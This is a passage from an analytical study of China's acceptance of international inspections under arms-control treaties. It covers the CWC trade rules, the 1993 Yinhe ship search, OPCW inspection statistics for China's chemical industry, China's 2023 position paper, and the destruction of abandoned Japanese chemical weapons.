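Both this view and the view that secrecy follows from military weakness predict easy access to civilian plants. Their predictions differ for a harmless factory that the government has not declared. A government worried only that inspections would help an enemy target its forces could let inspectors in. One that judges inspections by their terms might still refuse, because agreeing would let foreigners choose which sites to inspect.

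### Trade lost by staying outside

The CWC restricts chemical trade with countries that have not joined. Its verification annex sets different rules for each schedule:

- Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Since 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, members may neither sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members nor buy them from non-members.
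- Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies, among other things, that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes and will not pass them on.

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. It is on Schedule 2, so a company in a non-member state cannot buy it from a member or sell it to one, even for peaceful uses. The loss grows as more countries join, because non-members can trade the chemical only with each other.

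This would have given a country with a large chemical industry a strong reason to join eventually, but it explains China's timing less well. The ban on Schedule 2 trade was still three years away when China ratified in April 1997, so Beijing could have waited without losing much. By ratifying when it did, China became a founding member with a seat on the Executive Council, which better explains the date. Medeiros attributes Chinese and American cooperation on the treaty to shared concern about chemical weapons and does not mention trade.

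Other cases suggest that economic pressure has limited influence on Beijing. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995, and some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid further cuts. China still tested twice in 1996. In the nuclear negotiations of 1997, Washington offered to open trade in civilian nuclear technology. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that China's leaders cancelled two deals with Iran mainly to improve relations with the United States, since Chinese industry could already buy the technology from Russia, France and Canada. Trade restrictions under the CWC are harder to avoid because nearly every supplier belongs to it. The CTBT has no comparable trade penalty for countries that stay outside it.

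### Matching American obligations

Sha said that China had not ratified the CTBT because accepting a limit that the United States had avoided would increase the American lead, according to a collection of research papers that the CTBTO (2026) published with Chinese funding. He said in 2014 that the United States had urged others to conclude the treaty and then declined to ratify it, which suggested that it wanted to preserve its nuclear superiority. He believed that China would probably ratify if the United States did.

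The CWC supplies stronger evidence, because there both governments acted. China and the United States deposited their ratifications on the same day.

After that date, strict matching explains China's conduct less well. Medeiros writes that members of the US Congress delayed and complicated American implementation by trying to modify some of the treaty's requirements. China went ahead with declarations and inspections in the same period. If its leaders had insisted on equal performance as well as equal obligations, the American delays would have given them a good excuse to wait.

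Equal terms have not always been enough either. In June 2023 the US National Nuclear Security Administration proposed reciprocal observation at the American test site in Nevada, to reduce suspicion about experiments there that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the CTBTO collection, neither China nor Russia responded. Beijing may have thought that reciprocal visits would be riskier for China, since the United States has far more data from past tests. But a defender of the matching condition would then have to explain how to tell whether terms are equal before seeing China's answer.

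### How participation may have changed Chinese policy

The argument so far assumes that China's interests are fixed. A related claim is that taking part in treaties changed what Chinese officials knew and wanted.

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished adaptation from learning in a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*. A government adapts when it changes its tactics but keeps its goals, and it learns when it changes its goals or its basic beliefs about security. Johnston found that adaptation explained more of China's conduct up to that time. In *Social States* (2008), he argued that diplomats also respond to praise and to the embarrassment of standing alone, even if their beliefs about security stay the same. *Beyond Compliance* (2007), by Ann Kent, an Australian scholar of Chinese foreign policy, follows China's conduct in several international organisations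 and puts more weight on lasting change.

Medeiros estimated that by 2001 China had three to four times as many arms control experts as 20 years earlier. From the early 1980s Stanford University hosted researchers from Chinese foreign policy and military institutes. Some Chinese scholars trained through American exchanges later founded programmes at home, and their students entered government. Such experts can tell leaders what an inspection would reveal, replacing a general fear of foreigners with a specific risk that negotiators can bargain over.

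The government also created offices whose staff had professional reasons to support the treaties. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry set up a department for arms control and disarmament under Sha, with a division responsible for CWC compliance, while cutting staff elsewhere. A more recent example is China's National Data Centre, which advises the government on verifying the test ban. The CTBTO reported that its head, Robert Floyd, praised the staff's professionalism and technical ability when he visited the centre, though visiting officials are likely to praise their hosts.

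It is hard to tell whether the specialists changed the policy, the policy created a need for specialists, or both. Gill and Medeiros note that China needed more experts once it became active in arms control after the Cold War.

China's 1995 decision on the NPT provides more direct evidence that reputation mattered. The treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Sha said he had worked towards indefinite extension for almost three years, and learned only on arriving in New York that his government had decided to support a 25-year extension. He argued that many sponsors of indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, and that opposing them would be "politically wrong". He also argued that a fixed term would encourage other states to start preparing for nuclear weapons. More than 90 of the 178 members already supported indefinite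 extension, enough for the required majority, and Beijing changed its position.

Sha told this story 21 years later and put himself at the center of it. His point about the majority was that China would lose the vote anyway, which has little to do with reputation. The extension also did not require China to admit any inspectors.

Signing the CTBT was a greater military sacrifice for China. After France stopped testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. According to Gill and Medeiros, the Foreign Ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with it against military officials who wanted more tests. They caution that the leadership justified the decision by national interest and showed little sign of a more "internationalist" outlook. China may also have been further ahead in weapons design than foreigners assumed,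 which would have made stopping easier.

Praise had a similar effect on China's published defence policy. The government's 1995 white paper on arms control received a warmer response abroad than many Chinese officials had expected. Diplomats then pressed for a fuller paper on defence, which appeared in 1998. Both papers contained little new information, so the government gained goodwill while giving up little secrecy.

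Critics could answer that China was simply repairing its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Gill and Medeiros thought it no coincidence that much of China's cooperation came during that effort. Medeiros later qualified this for the NPT, noting that Chinese officials had begun debating membership before 1989, as the American-Soviet arms race eased and developing countries dropped their objections to the treaty. He thought the need to end China's isolation mainly explained when it announced its decision to join, during a visit by Japan's prime minister in August 1991.

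Cooperation was also easy to interrupt. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Beijing suspended nearly all its non-proliferation talks with Washington until July 2000. Medeiros warned that China might go back on some earlier pledges if the United States deployed missile defences. The suspension looks more like adaptation than learning, since officials who had come to value the talks for their own sake would have had less reason to stop them.

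### The Yinhe affair

Concern for reputation can also make a government resist inspection, especially when a rival has accused it in public. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran.

John Tkacik, a senior China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, gives an American account in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst 2018). In late July, US agencies obtained intelligence about the cargo that they considered "solid gold". American diplomats first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether exporting such chemicals would be illegal, and an official Tkacik believed was Sha replied that it would be. The US ambassador presented the accusation only after the ship had left Chinese ports.

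Beijing denied the allegation. The Independent's *US cargo threat* reported that Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, claimed to have "reliable information" and vowed to have the Yinhe inspected. It also reported that President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting American congressmen and that China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. US warships and aircraft followed the ship in and around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month.

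The governments eventually agreed on a search at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials were to direct it under the plan described in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). Chinese representatives and American experts also attended. According to Tkacik, the Americans went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. The search of the ship's 600 containers found no evidence of either chemical, as the State Department admitted in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

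What went wrong is still disputed. Tkacik thought the container might have missed the ship, or that China might have planted false information. Some American officials suggested the crew had dumped the chemicals at sea, which the state shipping line called "absolutely impossible", according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, told the Stanford News Service that the chemicals had been on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped their export. He said Beijing had learned of the planned shipment by intercepting an American agent's report.

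The Chinese government demanded an apology and $13 million. The State Department called the affair "unfortunate" but did not formally apologise. An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused Washington of pressing sovereign states "on the grounds of unfounded intelligence reports", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Chinese officials also used the incident to cast doubt on a separate American claim that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan. Tkacik recalled that Chinese officials afterwards cited the Yinhe whenever they wanted to dismiss American intelligence.

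Those statements concerned exports and sanctions, but the same reasoning applies to treaty inspections. The accuser can keep its sources secret, so the accused cannot easily show the mistake beforehand. The accused also bears most of the cost. Suppose *p* is the chance that an accusation is correct, *G* is what the accuser gains by exposing a real violation, and *L* is what it loses if the accusation is false. On average the accuser benefits from demanding a search if

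*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1, a 10 per cent chance of being right is enough, but if *L* rises to 10, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. The calculation leaves out the delay to the ship and the damage to China's reputation. A government in China's position would therefore want independent evidence, the approval of other members, or a penalty for abuse. The CWC partly meets this concern, since its Executive Council may consider making a state pay if it abuses the right to request a challenge inspection.

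China took a similar line in the test ban negotiations, which began four months after the Yinhe search. Sha objected that the CTBT gave national technical means the same status as international monitoring data, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. China had other reasons for this position, including its weaker satellites, so the Yinhe affair may have been more a justification for it than a cause.

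The affair is also an argument for inspection. Chinese denials had not persuaded Washington, partly because, as Medeiros notes, China had often denied arms transfers and later admitted them. A search under Saudi direction settled the two governments' weeks-long dispute in days. China had refused an American search but accepted one led by a third country with Chinese officials present, as the terms view predicts. But it agreed while the US Navy was following the ship, so pressure may explain the outcome equally well.

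### The risk of explaining everything afterwards

The main objection to this view is that a list of conditions can fit any outcome. If China accepts an inspection, supporters of the view can point to the conditions that the proposal met, and if China refuses, they can point to one that was missing. They can also add conditions after the fact. Before 1998, few people would have named American arms exports to Taiwan as a condition for Chinese reports to a UN register, but afterwards it was easy to add.

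Defenders can reply by stating beforehand what would count against each condition. The following tests would do so.

| Proposed condition | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Equal multilateral rules | China admits inspectors under a one-sided arrangement, or obstructs them under rules that bind all members equally |
| A part in writing the rules | China cooperates just as well under rules it had no part in writing |
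| Declared civilian sites | China refuses access to listed civilian plants, or readily opens undeclared or military sites |
| Trade lost by staying out | China cooperates just as well where outsiders face no trade penalty |
| Matching American obligations | China accepts inspections that the United States refuses, or refuses ones that the United States has accepted on the same terms |
| Learning through participation | China's cooperation does not increase as its specialists gain experience, or falls back whenever relations with Washington worsen |

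A single contrary case would refute the claim that a condition is necessary for China to accept inspection, but not the claim that it makes acceptance more likely. Supporting the weaker claim requires several cases in which that condition differs and most others stay the same, and there are few of these. The CWC met nearly all the conditions at once, so China's cooperation with it cannot show which of them mattered.

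The monitoring stations are harder to explain on this view. The CTBT's rules are multilateral, China helped to write them, and its own staff run the stations at fixed sites. If those terms were enough, the stations should have sent their data. A defender of the view can point to the treaty's lack of a trade penalty and to the United States' failure to ratify it, but must then expect the data to keep stopping for as long as neither changes.

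## Inspections of China's chemical industry

By the end of 2024, OPCW inspectors had made 508 visits to China's civilian chemical sites, and China was the first state to pass 500. This total is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because China has about a quarter of the chemical plants declared under the CWC and in 2016 received less than half as many inspections per plant as other countries. The treaty caps visits to most kinds of plant, and China was exactly at the cap in 2015 and 2016, so the low rate is not a sign of obstruction.

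### What the totals count

The OPCW's annual report gives only worldwide figures for industry inspections, so the national figures come from the Chinese government. Up to 2016, the main source is the yearly report of the National CWC Implementation Office (国家履行《禁止化学武器公约》工作办公室), which is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and coordinates the treaty work. *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)* lists 467 inspections of all kinds by the end of 2016, in the chapter *On-site Inspections by OPCW*. The previous year's report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, gave 429.

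Figures for later years are sparse. In a position paper for the CWC's Fifth Review Conference, the People's Republic of China (2023) counted 75 industrial inspections from 2018 to 2022. China's State Council Information Office counted 701 inspections of all kinds by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The March 2025 total of 710 from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is the most recent, but it does not separate industrial inspections from the rest.

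The yearly reports also break the inspections down by type. They call OCPFs "S4" facilities, after a fourth category in Chinese law.

| Inspections in China | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 sites | 7 | 8 |
| Schedule 3 sites | 11 | 7 |
| OCPFs | 9 | 13 |
| All industrial sites | 27 | 28 |
| Abandoned Japanese weapons | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 36 | 39 |

The 2016 figures contain a small error. The overview of the same report gives 38 inspections for the year, with 10 for abandoned weapons instead of 11, and the running total also rises by 38. Both sets of figures include 28 industrial inspections, as does a count by province, so that number is probably right. Eighteen of the 28 took place in the coastal provinces of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong.

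### Inspections per plant

In March 2016 China declared 1,347 industrial sites, according to *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, another chapter of the report. These were 46 Schedule 2 sites, 161 Schedule 3 sites and 1,140 OCPFs. China had 26 per cent of the 5,220 sites declared worldwide but received only 28, or 12 per cent, of the OPCW's 241 industry inspections that year.

| | Declared sites | Inspections in the year | Inspections per 100 sites |
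|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2016 | 1,347 | 28 | 2.1 |
| All other states, 2016 | 3,873 | 213 | 5.5 |
| Britain, 2023 | 82 | 5 | 6.1 |
| World, 2024 | 5,502 | 200 | 3.6 |

The figures for 2024 come from the OPCW (2025). The British site count is less certain because it adds up what appear to be the Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF columns in the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The figure of five inspections comes from the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

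India is a closer comparison because it also has a very large chemical industry. *Verification* (2024), by India's National Authority, lists inspections by year and type but not the number of declared sites. The treaty's yearly limit on Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections allows a rough estimate of that number. India received the maximum of 20 in both 2014 and 2017, which is possible only with at least 340 sites. Its rate in those two categories was therefore at most 5.9 inspections per 100 sites, compared with China's 1.5 in 2016.

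China's rate is low because of the same ceiling. With 1,301 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the formula of three plus 5 per cent would have allowed 68 inspections in 2016, but the fixed limit of 20 applied. China received 20 inspections that year, seven at Schedule 3 sites and 13 at OCPFs. It also received 20 in 2015, 11 and nine respectively. If the OPCW had carried out all 68 in 2016, China's overall rate would have been 5.6 per 100 sites, almost the same as the rate elsewhere.

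The ceiling does not cover Schedule 2 sites, and China's are not under-inspected. Inspectors visited 17 per cent of its declared Schedule 2 sites in 2016, compared with 9 per cent worldwide in 2024. The years differ, and the worldwide figure includes many sites too small for routine inspection, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. For OCPFs, the share inspected was lower in China (1.1 per cent) than worldwide (3 per cent). At the 2016 pace, inspectors would need almost 90 years to visit every Chinese OCPF once.

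A less cooperative government could have lowered these numbers by delaying visas or disputing access. China received the maximum number of inspections in two consecutive years, which is therefore good evidence that it met its obligations in those years, but does not show whether it would accept more than it has to.

### The fall between 2018 and 2022

The record is less clear for 2018 to 2022, when China received 75 industrial inspections, or 15 a year. It had received 136, or about 27 a year, in the five years to December 2016, according to *Endeavoring and Diligent in CWC Implementation* (2016), a speech on behalf of the industry ministry.

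The COVID-19 pandemic caused most of the fall by disrupting OPCW travel everywhere. The organisation carried out 241 industry inspections in both 2018 and 2019, but only 82 in 2020, 80 in 2021 and 160 in 2022. But China's share of the world total also fell, from 11.4 per cent in 2015–2016 to 9.3 per cent in 2018–2022. If China had kept its earlier share, it would have received about 92 inspections in those five years. India's share stayed at about 10 per cent. It received 83 industry inspections in 2018–2022, more than China, even without the three at Schedule 1 sites.

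China's long quarantine for foreign arrivals is the most likely reason for the shortfall of about 17 inspections. China says it showed "maximum flexibility" during the pandemic. It set up five temporary points of entry, received inspections in two consecutive weeks, let teams travel between provinces to visit several Schedule 2 sites on one trip, and admitted inspectors during public holidays. It says these measures helped reduce a backlog. Both accounts may be true, since China could have made exceptions to its quarantine and still been harder to visit than other countries. The OPCW may also have chosen to send its teams to countries where they would lose less time. Published figures do not show how many planned inspections in China the OPCW postponed, or at whose request.

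Access seems to have recovered afterwards. Of the inspections up to the end of 2016, 107 concerned abandoned weapons, so at most 360 were industrial. The industrial total reached 508 by the end of 2024, which means China received at least 148 more from 2017 to 2024. Since 75 of those took place from 2018 to 2022, at least 73 took place in 2017, 2023 and 2024, or about 24 a year. This assumes that both government bodies counted inspections in the same way.

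### The national system behind each inspection

China prepares for inspections at several levels of government. At the top, a joint meeting of 17 government bodies coordinates the reception of the OPCW, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The joint meeting named international inspections as a key task at its seventh plenary session in May 2025, as reported in gmt8press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Below it are the industry ministry's office and the local agencies.

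Companies enter their data in an online system, which began full operation in 2016. Local and national officials review the entries before China sends its declaration to The Hague. The legal basis is the 1995 regulations on controlled chemicals, which require companies to have a licence to build plants for these chemicals and to produce, use or trade them. The government therefore has a list of the more sensitive plants that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report.

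The ministry treats an OPCW inspection as a political test. In December 2016, the speaker called inspections "sudden, random, mandatory and highly time-bound" and told local officials they would have to answer for major problems that damaged the country's interests or image. That year the ministry also began giving certificates to companies that passed.

These incentives probably improve compliance, because an official who fears blame will want accurate declarations and a plant in good order. But they also give that official a reason to hide problems from the inspectors and from Beijing. The five days' notice given before an OCPF inspection is enough time for a county office to fix a problem or hide it.

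In *Implement CWC for Achievements in Chemistry Only to Benefit Human Beings*, Huai Jinpeng (2016), then vice-minister of industry, acknowledged that some companies did not follow the rules and that some local authorities supervised them poorly. The ministry's speaker made similar complaints eight months later and said that violations happened "from time to time". Both men were talking about compliance with China's own chemical regulations, and neither described a case involving weapons.

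### From arrival to report

Because inspection reports are confidential, the best public description of how Chinese officials expect an inspection to go comes from a rehearsal. In August 2016 the ministry staged one at a state-owned petrochemical plant in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, which had no OPCW inspection that year. According to the National CWC Implementation Office's account, *Jin Shubo Supervised Xinjiang Inspection Exercise by NCIO*, the exercise strictly followed the OPCW's procedure.

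People playing the inspectors spoke English and talked to their Chinese escorts through an interpreter. A plant representative gave the opening briefing and answered questions. The team then toured the production units, the control room, the analysis laboratory and the repair shop. It checked annual statements, monthly reports, logs, ledgers and the business licence. It concluded that the activities on site matched the declaration and that there were no Schedule 1 chemicals.

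About 50 people from local offices and large companies watched, as did the head of the ministry's Discipline Inspection Group, the Communist Party body that polices the ministry's officials. The exercise taught how to pass an inspection, and the published account mentions no disputes or requests that the hosts refused. It suggests that Chinese plants learn to expect questions about their paperwork as well as their equipment.

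India prepares its plants in much the same way. An advance team of escorts from the National Authority goes to the plant to help with the briefing. Indian law also makes it an offence to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection. Government escorts at a Chinese plant are therefore ordinary practice and do not indicate unusual control.

Inspectors rarely take samples in any country. China had one inspection with sampling and analysis in 2015 and one in 2016, both at Schedule 2 sites, out of 11 worldwide each year. That roughly matches its share of all industry inspections. The OPCW did almost no sampling during the pandemic and only six inspections with sampling in 2024. At most plants, in China and elsewhere, inspectors therefore rely on what they see and on the company's records.

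A Chinese official who disagrees with the team still countersigns its preliminary findings, and China records the objection in its comments on the final report. If the dispute leaves an unresolved "uncertainty", other governments could learn of it in the Executive Council. Because the administration punishes damage to the national image, officials have a strong reason to settle questions before the inspectors leave.

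### Errors and findings

China states that all the inspection reports from 2018 to 2022 showed it fulfilling its obligations "faithfully and earnestly". No published OPCW or Chinese report mentions an uncertainty at a Chinese plant, but the OPCW does not publish its findings by country, so outsiders cannot check China's claim.

The worldwide results make the claim plausible if it allows for clerical mistakes. In the 200 industry inspections of 2024, the OPCW recorded no uncertainties. Eleven inspections raised an issue requiring further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Incorrect declarations led to three more OCPF visits, to plants that were not open to inspection. If China received about a tenth of that year's inspections and had an average record, around 11 of its plants would have needed to add information to their declarations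 and about one would have raised an issue requiring further attention.

China has acknowledged that its companies have trouble with declarations. The hardest part is deciding whether a product counts as one of the organic chemicals that make a plant an OCPF, and whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The government commissioned a catalogue of about 9,000 such chemicals, with their codes, formulas and main uses. It checked the catalogue with the OPCW's Secretariat and published it in 2019 for anyone to download. The catalogue makes companies' mistakes easier to spot, which suggests that the government is not trying to hide plants.

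An undeclared plant is a bigger problem than a wrong code, and even a perfect inspection record would not show whether factories are missing from the declared list. The *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* puts the number of sites China had declared at 1,425 in March 2015. A year later, the number had fallen to 1,347. Closures could explain the fall, since Chinese chemical companies were struggling at the time and local governments were moving plants into industrial parks. So could changes in how companies classified their products.

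### What China proposed in 2023

China submitted its position paper on industry inspections in spring 2023. In it, China states that it has more declared and more inspected facilities than any other member, and asks for changes to how the OPCW selects and judges sites. Three of the requests would affect how often inspectors visit China or what they may conclude there.

#### Fewer repeat visits to some Schedule 2 plants

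China proposes that the OPCW review the risk posed by plants declared under entry 2B04 of the treaty's Schedule 2 and reinspect them less often. The entry covers a family of phosphorus compounds, some of which manufacturers use as flame retardants. Demand for these retardants has grown because of health and environmental concerns about older ones. China, citing the Secretariat, says 2B04 plants make up 60 to 70 per cent of all declared Schedule 2 facilities.

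The complaint has some merit. The treaty requires the Secretariat to base the frequency of Schedule 2 inspections on risk, and inspecting a factory that makes flame retardants for sofas is probably not the best use of inspectors' time. But this family of chemicals is on the list because it has the same chemical bond as some nerve agents, including sarin, and a plant with experience of such compounds is closer to being able to make a weapon than most plants are. Large commercial production also makes a small diversion harder to notice.

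China would gain little from the change. If 65 per cent of its Schedule 2 inspections were at 2B04 plants and the OPCW had halved the number at those plants, China would have avoided two or three of its eight Schedule 2 inspections in 2016, and its total industrial inspections would have fallen from 28 to about 25.

China argues that some Schedule 2 chemicals no longer meet one of the criteria for that schedule because industry now makes them in large quantities, but it asks only for more research. If members later moved these chemicals to Schedule 3, the plants would come under the ceiling of 20 inspections, which China already reaches, so inspections of them would replace others instead of adding to the total. Inspectors would also have less time on site and a weaker right to see records.

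#### Geographical spread as the main weight for OCPFs

The Secretariat expects OCPF inspections to reach a "tipping point" within five to eight years, when the number of states with uninspected OCPFs will have fallen from 50 to 30 and the random draw will concentrate on those 30. China, which has more than a thousand such plants, would be one of them.

China wants equitable geographical distribution to be the main factor in the draw. It suggests that a plant first inspected long enough ago should count as uninspected again, which would bring plants in smaller countries back into the draw. It cites a 2011 Executive Council guideline that no state with inspectable plants should go more than about eight years between industry inspections.

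The treaty names both geographical spread and the characteristics of each site as factors, without ranking them. If the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 had been allocated by number of plants, China, with a quarter of the plants, would have received about 34, well above its ceiling. An equal split among the 80 states with such plants would have given it one or two. The 13 it received in 2016 were a compromise between these two approaches.

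Fairness is a weaker argument here than for Schedule 2, because the ceiling prevents the tipping point from raising China's Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections above 20 a year, the number it received in 2015 and 2016. China's proposal could bring the number below 20, and the OPCW would then make second visits to plants in small countries while hundreds of Chinese plants waited for their first. However, a plant that passed an inspection in 2005 may have new owners and equipment, and members that are hardly ever inspected will stop supporting the treaty.

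#### Less discretion for inspectors

China also asks the OPCW to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion when evaluating inspection outcomes". It wants simpler procedures, a better way to settle disagreements so that they disrupt production less, and member states' approval for any temporary measure the Secretariat takes.

Companies in any country might ask for the same. An inspector who marks a missing figure as an issue at one plant but lets it pass at another treats them unfairly, and a fixed standard would also make results easier to compare. But a checklist works best against mistakes people have already thought of. If a plant has an unexplained reactor or more ventilation than a paint additive requires, inspectors need the freedom to write that something looks wrong before they can prove it, and a host that has studied the checklist would benefit most if they lost that freedom.

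#### Complaint or evasion

The paper can be read as a reasonable complaint from the country that does the most work. It cites treaty clauses, and several of its proposals would make inspections more effective. It recommends that repeat visits to OCPFs focus on plants with earlier uncertainties or large changes in output, and that the Secretariat build a database to help states identify chemicals correctly. It also asks for common rules on recording imports and exports. States declared 807 larger transfers between members for 2023, of which 567 showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. Discrepancies this numerous and widespread support China's view that most result from different accounting methods rather than deliberate falsehood.

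The other reading is based on the effect of the three main requests, each of which would leave China with fewer inspections or inspectors with less power. The paper does not suggest raising the ceiling of 20, although that would be the simplest way to inspect more of China's uninspected plants. It also recommends concentrating on-site sampling on higher-risk Schedule 2 plants because the equipment is expensive to transport, which would keep the most revealing technique away from most of China's chemical industry.

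The paper supports the milder version of each reading. China is trying to reduce its burden by only a few inspections a year, through the member states' usual procedures, and does not threaten to refuse anything. Its concerns are not unusual, since members discussed Schedule 2 risk assessment, the selection of OPCFs and longer notice periods in the OPCW's 2024 industry consultations.

### What the inspections imply for the three explanations

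Beijing has admitted foreign inspectors hundreds of times and advertises the fact. In 2016 the ministry's speaker said the authorities had given up their old habit of "self-enclosure" in favour of publicity, and China's events for the treaty's 25th anniversary in 2022 drew more than 220,000 participants. This record is hardest to reconcile with the simplest form of the view that secrecy follows from the political system.

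The revised view, that the Party tolerates inspectors because their findings stay confidential, is still plausible. The government publishes the number and location of visits and says that all went well, but it does not publish the inspectors' criticisms.

Inspectors' ready access to civilian plants also fits the view that secrecy follows from military weakness, but it is only a weak test of that view. Access to plants that also supply the armed forces would be a better test, but the published figures do not show which plants these are.

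The evidence best fits the view that Beijing judges each inspection by its terms, mainly because of the position paper. China accepts the inspections as an obligation and bargains over how often they happen, how sites are selected and how much discretion inspectors have. It appeals to equal treatment and to the wording of a treaty it helped to write. But a government with no legal way to refuse would also behave this way, so evidence from the chemical industry alone cannot show whether China is acting on a preference for good terms or out of respect for a binding rule.

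More detailed data could show which explanation best fits China's record. The OPCW has a record of every issue and uncertainty by country, and of the inspections it planned but did not carry out between 2020 and 2022. It also knows which requests for records, samples or access to a building each host turned down. If Chinese refusals cluster at plants owned by defence companies, that would support the explanation based on military weakness. Refusals at plants with a recent accident or corruption case would point to the Party's need to control information. If China objects mainly when inspectors go beyond the declared chemicals, regardless of who owns the plant, that would suggest the terms of inspection matter most.

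None of this would reveal a plant that China never declared. One way to look for such plants is to compare the list of declared plants with company registries, environmental permits and customs records. The registries and permits are partly public, but the list is not, so at present only the OPCW and the governments that receive the declarations can make the comparison.

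## Military chemical sites, abandoned Japanese weapons and inspection on accusation

Few international inspections in China have covered the country's own facilities outside the civilian chemical industry. Of the 701 inspections China had received by the end of 2024, 193 took place outside civilian industrial sites, and most of those concerned munitions that Japan left behind in 1945. At most about 20 could have involved Chinese military laboratories or former weapons plants. No government has requested a challenge inspection in China, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one.

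### The 193 inspections outside civilian industry

OPCW (2024) counted 168 inspections of abandoned weapons in China by September 2024. Subtracting these from the total of 193 leaves 25 others, though the real number is probably a little smaller because the total runs to December. The *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 146 inspections of abandoned weapons as of April 2023, so the count rose by 22 in about 17 months. At that pace there would have been about four more by the end of 2024, leaving 21 others.

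Many of the 21 were probably visits to one military laboratory. The CWC lets each member run a "single small-scale facility" that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents. Armed forces use the chemicals to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them at any time for all permitted purposes combined.

China's facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019, and China received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022. China therefore admits inspectors to an active military site, but it declared the site itself, and the treaty requires every state that wants such a laboratory to admit inspectors.

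Some of the 21 may have been visits to old weapons plants. China declared in 1997 that it had dismantled a small offensive chemical weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The treaty requires a state with such a past to declare its production plants and let inspectors confirm that it has destroyed or converted them.

The Chinese figures do not list inspections of old weapons plants separately. The Foreign Ministry's total of 621 inspections by April 2023 is the sum of 146 for abandoned weapons and 475 under Article VI, which covers industry and permitted laboratories. The plants come under Article V, so the ministry either left those visits out or counted them in another category.

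If all 21 visits were to the laboratory, they would average one every 16 months since 1997. But the industry ministry's breakdowns for 2015 and 2016 show none, so visits were probably more frequent in the early years. This is only an inference from totals, but it would fit with inspectors also checking old weapons plants in those years.

At most about 20 OPCW inspections could have verified the dismantling of the old programme, although the Arms Control Association writes that over 500 did. Its figure matches the total number of industry inspections, and inspections of commercial sites such as pesticide factories cannot confirm that the army has closed a weapons plant.

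China seems to have disclosed less about past weapons programmes that inspectors could not check. The U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production sites in Beijing and Lingbao. China has filed yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) since 1989 without mentioning either site or any such programme. Filing these reports is only a political commitment, and the BWC has no inspectorate to check them.

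If the American assessment is right, Beijing admitted to one old programme under a binding treaty with inspectors and concealed another under a treaty without them. This would support the view that a treaty's terms affect how openly China complies. China's State Council Information Office also calls for a legally binding BWC protocol with effective verification, although supporting a protocol that does not yet exist commits China to little.

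### How the abandoned weapons regime works

Japanese troops buried or dumped chemical munitions across China just before their defeat. By 2023 searchers had found them at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and other regions. China's State Council Information Office says these weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war.

The CWC requires Japan, as the state that abandoned the weapons, to provide the money, technology, experts and facilities to destroy them. China must provide appropriate cooperation. In memoranda signed in 1999 and 2012, China agreed that the weapons could be destroyed on its soil.

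Chinese and Japanese teams investigate a suspected site, dig up the munitions and identify them. China declares the finds to the OPCW and had submitted 59 declarations by April 2023. It also stores recovered munitions at Japan's request until a plant can destroy them. The largest plant is at Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Mobile units have finished work in Nanjing, Shijiazhuang and Wuhan.

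The OPCW's Executive Council approves the destruction plan and its deadline. Inspectors then verify the work through site visits, monitoring and recording equipment, and document checks. China received one inspection online in October 2022, when the pandemic kept inspectors away.

The Chinese military helps host some of the foreign visitors. In September 2019, a delegation from the Executive Council met Major General Ci Guowei, head of the Defence Ministry's office for international military cooperation, among other officials (OPCW 2019).

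Japan was originally supposed to finish destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China by 2007. It has missed four deadlines, and the current plan expires in 2027.

| Date | Items found or declared | Items destroyed | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | About 76,300 | Over 53,500 | OPCW |
| March 2023 | Not given | 65,903 | China |
| September 2024 | Over 127,000 | Over 105,000 | OPCW |

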